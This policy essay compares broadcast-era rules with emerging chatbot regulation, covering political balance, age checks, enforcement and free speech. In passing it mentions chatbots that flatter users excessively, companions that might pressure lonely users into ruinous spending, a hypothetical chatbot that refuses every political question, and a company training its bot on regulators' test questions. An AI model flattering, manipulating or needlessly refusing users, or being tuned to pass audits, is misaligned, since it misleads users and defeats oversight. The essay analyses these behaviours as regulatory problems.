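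The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A companion that pressured lonely users into ruinous spending might break that rule, but a chatbot that was merely sarcastic or conservative wouldn't. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and minors. It applies more clearly to Grok's public replies on X than to a private conversation in a separate app. SpaceX told investors that the AI Act was a regulatory risk for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

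China regulates both how chatbots behave and what opinions they express. Five government agencies issued its measures on anthropomorphic AI, partly to safeguard national security (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The draft would have barred obscenity, gambling and insults, as well as content that endangers national security (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). Earlier Chinese rules required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

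### Without scarce frequencies, who can demand balance?

The US Supreme Court accepted the scarcity of broadcast frequencies as grounds for the Fairness Doctrine but refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in print, although the law's defenders argued that a few owners had come to dominate the press. In 1997 the Court also declined to treat the internet like broadcasting.

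Leading chatbots are scarce in a different sense, because few companies can afford to build one. After *Tornillo*, that probably doesn't justify a duty of balance. Americans can also choose from at least seven well-known chatbots, while most had fewer television channels than that when the Court upheld the doctrine.

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) avoids the problem by treating the government as a customer. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can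 buy.

That duty is weaker than it sounds. It covers only intentional leans, and much of the leftward lean that researchers have found may be an accident of training. The order also tells officials to let companies comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore build in a partisan judgment and still meet the neutrality principle by making it plain to users. The model would also have to be truthful, however, and an agency could decline to buy it.

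*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by White House budget director Vought (2025), explains how agencies should apply the order. An agency must request at least four things from the seller: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. It may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. If a company breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the company pay for removing the model.

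Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies only have to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. New contracts have had to include the terms since the day Vought issued the guidance.

Agencies were still working out the details in late 2026. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The disputed parts included the draft's "unbiased AI principles." The final language took effect on October 19 with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days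 later, the Pentagon published its own guidance on truth-seeking and neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Why balance is hard to define in a private conversation

Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives ask a chatbot about the minimum wage. The chatbot gives every liberal the case for raising it and every conservative the case against. Its answers as a whole are balanced, but no user has heard both sides from it. A regulator who wants to forbid this has to decide exactly what must be balanced.

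| What must be balanced | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| All answers to all users | The chatbot could tell each side what it wants to hear |
| Every answer | A user who wants a speech for one side couldn't get one |
| Each conversation | The opposing view could arrive after most users had left |
| All answers to one user over time | The company would have to keep a record of each user's political conversations |

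A broadcaster's programme doesn't raise most of these problems, because every viewer receives the same one and no viewer has commissioned it. British broadcasters also rely on human editors to judge what "due impartiality" requires for each subject, but a popular chatbot gives far too many answers for an editor to check.

Complaints would also be hard to bring. The preacher's attack on Fred Cook was public, so Cook could demand time to reply. But a politician whom a chatbot insults in 10,000 private conversations may never find out. Regulators could use test users with different politics, as Timoneda did, but a company could train its chatbot on the questions those users were likely to ask.

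Experts also disagree about what neutral means. Brookings found no widely accepted definition and cites researchers who consider a moderate position a political perspective like any other. On some questions, accuracy and balance conflict. An answer that gives equal space to the view that humans aren't warming the climate would be balanced but misleading. The order on "woke AI" requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority.

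A chatbot can also satisfy a duty of balance by refusing every political question. To prevent that, a regulator would need a rule like the Fairness Doctrine's requirement that broadcasters cover controversial issues. Such a rule would force a company to answer questions about abortion that it would rather avoid.

A narrower rule might work better. A regulator could require chatbots to help equally well with matching requests from opposite political sides, which is the standard Anthropic's test uses. That rule would miss a political lean in answers to open questions. Brookings wants a shared standard that outsiders can check.

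### Replacing the clock with an age check

Broadcasters could protect children by moving provocative programmes to later hours. A chatbot has no schedule, so a 12-year-old can open it at any time. But a chatbot company can give adults and children different personas at the same time, if it can tell whether a user is a child.

SB 243 protects only users whom a company knows to be minors, so a company that never asks users' ages has few duties. Adam's Law removes that advantage by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, those protections turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Few companies with general-purpose chatbots could accept these limits for adults, so the law in effect pushes them towards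 age checks.

In apps, the age check will rely mostly on a signal from the phone's operating system, which puts the user in one of four age groups. On the web, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow regulations that California's attorney general has proposed. Under these, companies could use a face scan, an identity document or a cryptographic proof of age, but not the user's own statement of their age.

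Age checks are more precise than a late-night slot, because children could stay up to watch and adults who went to bed early missed the programme. But age checks require adults to reveal something about themselves, which a late-night slot didn't, and any system will misjudge some people's ages, as OpenAI's did.

If age checks work, they should make personas for children more alike, because every company has to meet the same limits. They could also make personas for adults more provocative. A company that reliably knows who is an adult has less reason to keep its main product suitable for everyone, much as the family viewing hour left the networks free to show the same programmes after nine.

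### Could companies agree on a code?

Chatbot companies that wrote a joint code would face the same antitrust worry as the broadcasters did. A joint promise not to sell erotic chat would be riskier than an agreement to use one method of measuring political bias, because the companies would be withholding something that customers want to buy. If they only shared a method of measuring bias, each could still sell whatever persona it liked.

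A statute largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its rivals. A statute can also bind companies that would never have signed a code. The EU has tried an intermediate approach, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that officials helped to organise. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety, but not tone or slant.

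### What replaces the threat to a licence?

Unlike broadcasters, chatbot companies in the United States have no licence to lose, so the rules depend on fines, lawsuits and lost contracts.

Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting all year would be about $5.5 million, roughly what OpenAI earns in an hour. That could hurt a small companion app but would hardly affect a large company, except through bad publicity.

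California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 100,000 users could each prove one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention for the potential size of claims. But users have to prove an injury, which is easier after a suicide attempt than after months of excessive praise.

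The federal government can end a contract, but only with companies that sell to it. Even those companies could give agencies a neutral version and the public a provocative one, since a system prompt is easy to change. The order may therefore have little effect on the chatbots most people use. It would have more effect if companies found it simpler to train one neutral model for everybody.

China comes closest to licensing chatbots. Rules from 2023 require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the 2026 measures also hold providers liable if they don't comply. These rules give officials a powerful way to enforce both protections for users and political conformity.

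### Where would provocative personas go?

Howard Stern escaped indecency fines by moving to satellite radio, which the rules didn't cover. California has made this harder for chatbot companies by applying its laws to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state, whatever their technology or business model. The exceptions are fairly narrow and include customer service bots and video game characters that can't discuss sex or mental health.

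The UK's Online Safety Act shows the risk of defining what a law covers by older technology. Parliament passed it in 2023 mainly to regulate social media and search engines. Ofcom interpreted the Act as covering chatbots that let users share content with one another, search several websites or produce pornography. A chatbot that only held one-to-one conversations could fall outside it, and in February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

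People can also download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company watches the conversation and no regulator can easily reach it. Vought exempts models from the contract terms if agencies get them under a free, open-source licence, though he advises officials to check these models before use.

Stern reached a smaller audience after he moved, and strict rules would probably shrink the audience for provocative chatbots too. Most children won't install a model themselves. Those who do, or who find an obscure foreign site, could end up worse off, because those chatbots may have no procedure for a user who mentions suicide. Users seem to want little extra flattery, so a rule that only reduces it is unlikely to drive many people away. A ban on erotic roleplay for adults would drive away many more.

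### Is chatbot output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits American governments' control of speech, but courts have said little about whether it protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.ai. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway wasn't prepared to accept that at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, though she agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

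The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, and that a government can't override those choices just to improve the balance of opinion. The majority left open whether this reasoning applies to a feed that only responds to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company expresses anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

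By that reasoning, a persona that employees have written down and trained into a model should have a stronger claim to protection than one that emerges from thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic, for example, could point to the character it has described for Claude. A company whose chatbot became sycophantic by accident would struggle to argue that the flattery was the company's own message. But a company that claims a persona as its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility when the chatbot harms someone.

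The case against protecting chatbot output as speech is that no person chooses the particular words or believes them. A company can't predict most of its chatbot's answers. A better argument for protection may be the users' right to receive speech, because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. People can want to hear an opinion or a dirty joke whether or not a human wrote it.

If courts treat the output as speech, each of the four kinds of rule would face different obstacles. Courts readily let governments make companies disclose plain facts about a product, so a notice that a chatbot isn't human should be fairly safe. Age checks gained support in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. Limits on manner are less certain to survive. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, because a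 state can't simply decide that a new kind of speech is unsuitable for children. A company could use the same argument against the ban on simulated romance, and California would reply that it is regulating a product's conduct towards a vulnerable user.

A duty of political balance would be the hardest to defend, given *Tornillo* and *Moody*. The government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy, but the Court has ruled that it can't use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme it pays for. In 2024, in a case between the National Rifle Association and a New York regulator, the Court also held that officials can't informally coerce companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. The dispute over the family viewing hour never produced such a clear ruling. It can still be hard to tell coercion from persuasion when an official controls contracts that the company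 wants.

### The case for common standards

Without a rule, a company that restrains itself may lose users to one that doesn't. Suppose two companion apps for teenagers each earn 10 when neither uses romance and constant notifications to keep people talking. If only one uses them, it earns 12 and the other earns 7. If both do, lawsuits and complaints reduce each app's earnings to 9. Each company earns more by using these methods whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. A law that bans the methods for everyone gives them that result. The National Association of Broadcasters tried to achieve the same kind of restraint through voluntary promises in 1926 and failed.

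The argument holds only if provocation wins users. The evidence for this is mixed for sycophancy, since people seem to like a moderate amount but not more. It is stronger for sexual content, which apparently accounts for much of Grok's traffic. Competition also doesn't always prevent restraint. OpenAI dropped its adult mode even though no law prohibited it, but it had more to lose than a small companion app would.

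Standards can also protect people who have no say in the market and whom more choice between chatbots would not help, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger edits.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law and that the state Senate had passed the bill by 39 votes to none. One possible explanation for OpenAI's support is that a company that expects to behave well anyway benefits when its rivals must do the same. A less flattering one is that a large company can afford to comply with rules that smaller companies can't.

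### The case against them

If risk assessments, audits and age checks cost $2 million a year, a company with 100 million paying users would spend two cents per user, while a newcomer with 50,000 would spend $40. Adam's Law has no general exemption for small companies, though it reduces the burden by allowing one audit for several similar chatbots and accepting work done for other laws. Because newcomers are the most likely to offer an unusual persona, the costs could still make the market more uniform as well as more concentrated.

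Large companies also have more influence over what the rules contain. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill on children's chatbots, because he considered its restrictions too broad. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (April 2026) opposed the bill that became Adam's Law unless legislators amended it. Earlier drafts included punitive damages and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks, but the final version did not. The changes may have had other causes, but few small companies can lobby through a whole legislative session.

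The political objection is that whoever enforces neutrality also defines it. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. It names no conservative counterpart. When Vought restated the neutrality principle for agencies, he left out the words "such as DEI". That makes the wording more even-handed, but a later administration could apply it to conservative ideas. Both parties used the Fairness Doctrine against broadcasters they disliked.

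This objection is much weaker against a limit on session length or a required notice that a chatbot isn't human, because an official can enforce either without judging anyone's opinions. A ban on "excessive" praise would require officials to use more judgment, but not about politics.

Lawmakers could answer the objection about cost by exempting small companies, but provocative personas could then move to those companies, as Stern moved to satellite radio. A 14-year-old could find an exempt companion app as easily as a regulated one, so an exemption based on risk to children would be safer than one based on size.
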